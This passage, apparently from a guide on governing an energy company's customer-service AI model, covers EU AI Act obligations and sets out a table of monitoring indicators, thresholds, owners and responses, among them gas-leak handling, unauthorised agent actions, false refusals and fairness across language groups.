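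An assistant that only answers billing questions is probably not high-risk, because under the July amendments a system intended solely for user assistance does not perform a safety function. That exclusion is less certain to apply if the company also designs the assistant to detect gas leaks. A model that decides who may pay by instalments would need separate legal review, because Annex III covers access to essential services.

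Other rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that companies must disclose chatbot use to customers from August 2026. The amendments also allow providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that this permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

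According to Rao and colleagues, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to monitor AI systems continuously. New York City's requirement for employers is narrower and concerns bias audits. An operator that does only what the law requires could therefore know very little about how its assistant affects customers.

### A set for the energy company

The table below gives the company one target, eight guardrails and two diagnostics. All thresholds are illustrative. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, so the company decides how often to check each indicator based on how fast harm can build up and how soon the data arrive.

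Staff respond to every confirmed gas or unauthorised-action case, so those two guardrails need no statistical threshold. The 20% calibration limit comes from the earlier comparison of the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of a handover to staff. The two outcome indicators count everyone who opened the help page, which any comparison with a holdout requires.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Instrument | Frequency | Role | Owner and response |
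|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: corrected bills | Overcharged customers whose bill the company corrects within a month | All overcharged customers who opened the help page | Billing records, compared with the holdout | Monthly | Target | No gain over the holdout in three months: head of customer service looks for the bottleneck |
| Outcome: missed payments | Customers in debt who miss a payment within three months | All customers in debt who opened the help page | Payment records, compared with the holdout | Quarterly | Guardrail | More than two points above the holdout: debt manager stops the assistant from setting up plans |
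| Quality: wrong prices | Conversations with a wrong price | 400 random tariff conversations | Staff with the tariff table | Weekly | Guardrail | Eight or more in two samples: product manager restores the previous version |
| Quality: test questions | Wrong answers | 300 questions with known answers | Software | Daily | Diagnostic | After an alarm: engineer uses the results to date and locate the fault |
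| Quality: thumbs-down | Thumbs-down ratings | All conversations that day | Product log | Daily | Diagnostic | Unusual rise: support analyst reads the rated conversations |
| Safety: gas leaks | Reports of a possible leak that did not get the emergency instruction | All reports of a possible leak | Classifier, staff reading and a random sample of the rest | During each conversation, with a weekly estimate | Guardrail | Every case: duty manager phones the customer at once |
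| Safety: unauthorised actions | Tasks that include an action outside the permitted list | All tasks the agent attempts | Action log | Continuous | Guardrail | Every case: duty engineer blocks the action and reviews it |
| Refusal: false refusals | Legitimate requests the assistant declines | All legitimate requests | Staff reading of declined requests and a sample of the rest | Weekly | Guardrail | Above 1.3%: policy manager reviews recent filter changes |
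| Refusal: missed refusals | Requests the assistant answers against policy | All requests that policy says to decline | Stratified sample read by staff | Monthly | Guardrail | Above 12%: security manager tightens the filter |
| Calibration: doubtful answers | Wrong answers in the lowest confidence band the assistant may send | All answers in that band | Staff labels on a random sample | Monthly | Guardrail | Above 20%: data analyst raises the confidence threshold |
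| Fairness: success by language | Requests the assistant handles correctly and completely | 800 requests from each language group, adjusted to the same mix | Staff who read the language | Quarterly | Guardrail | Fall of five points in any group: product manager routes that group's requests to staff |
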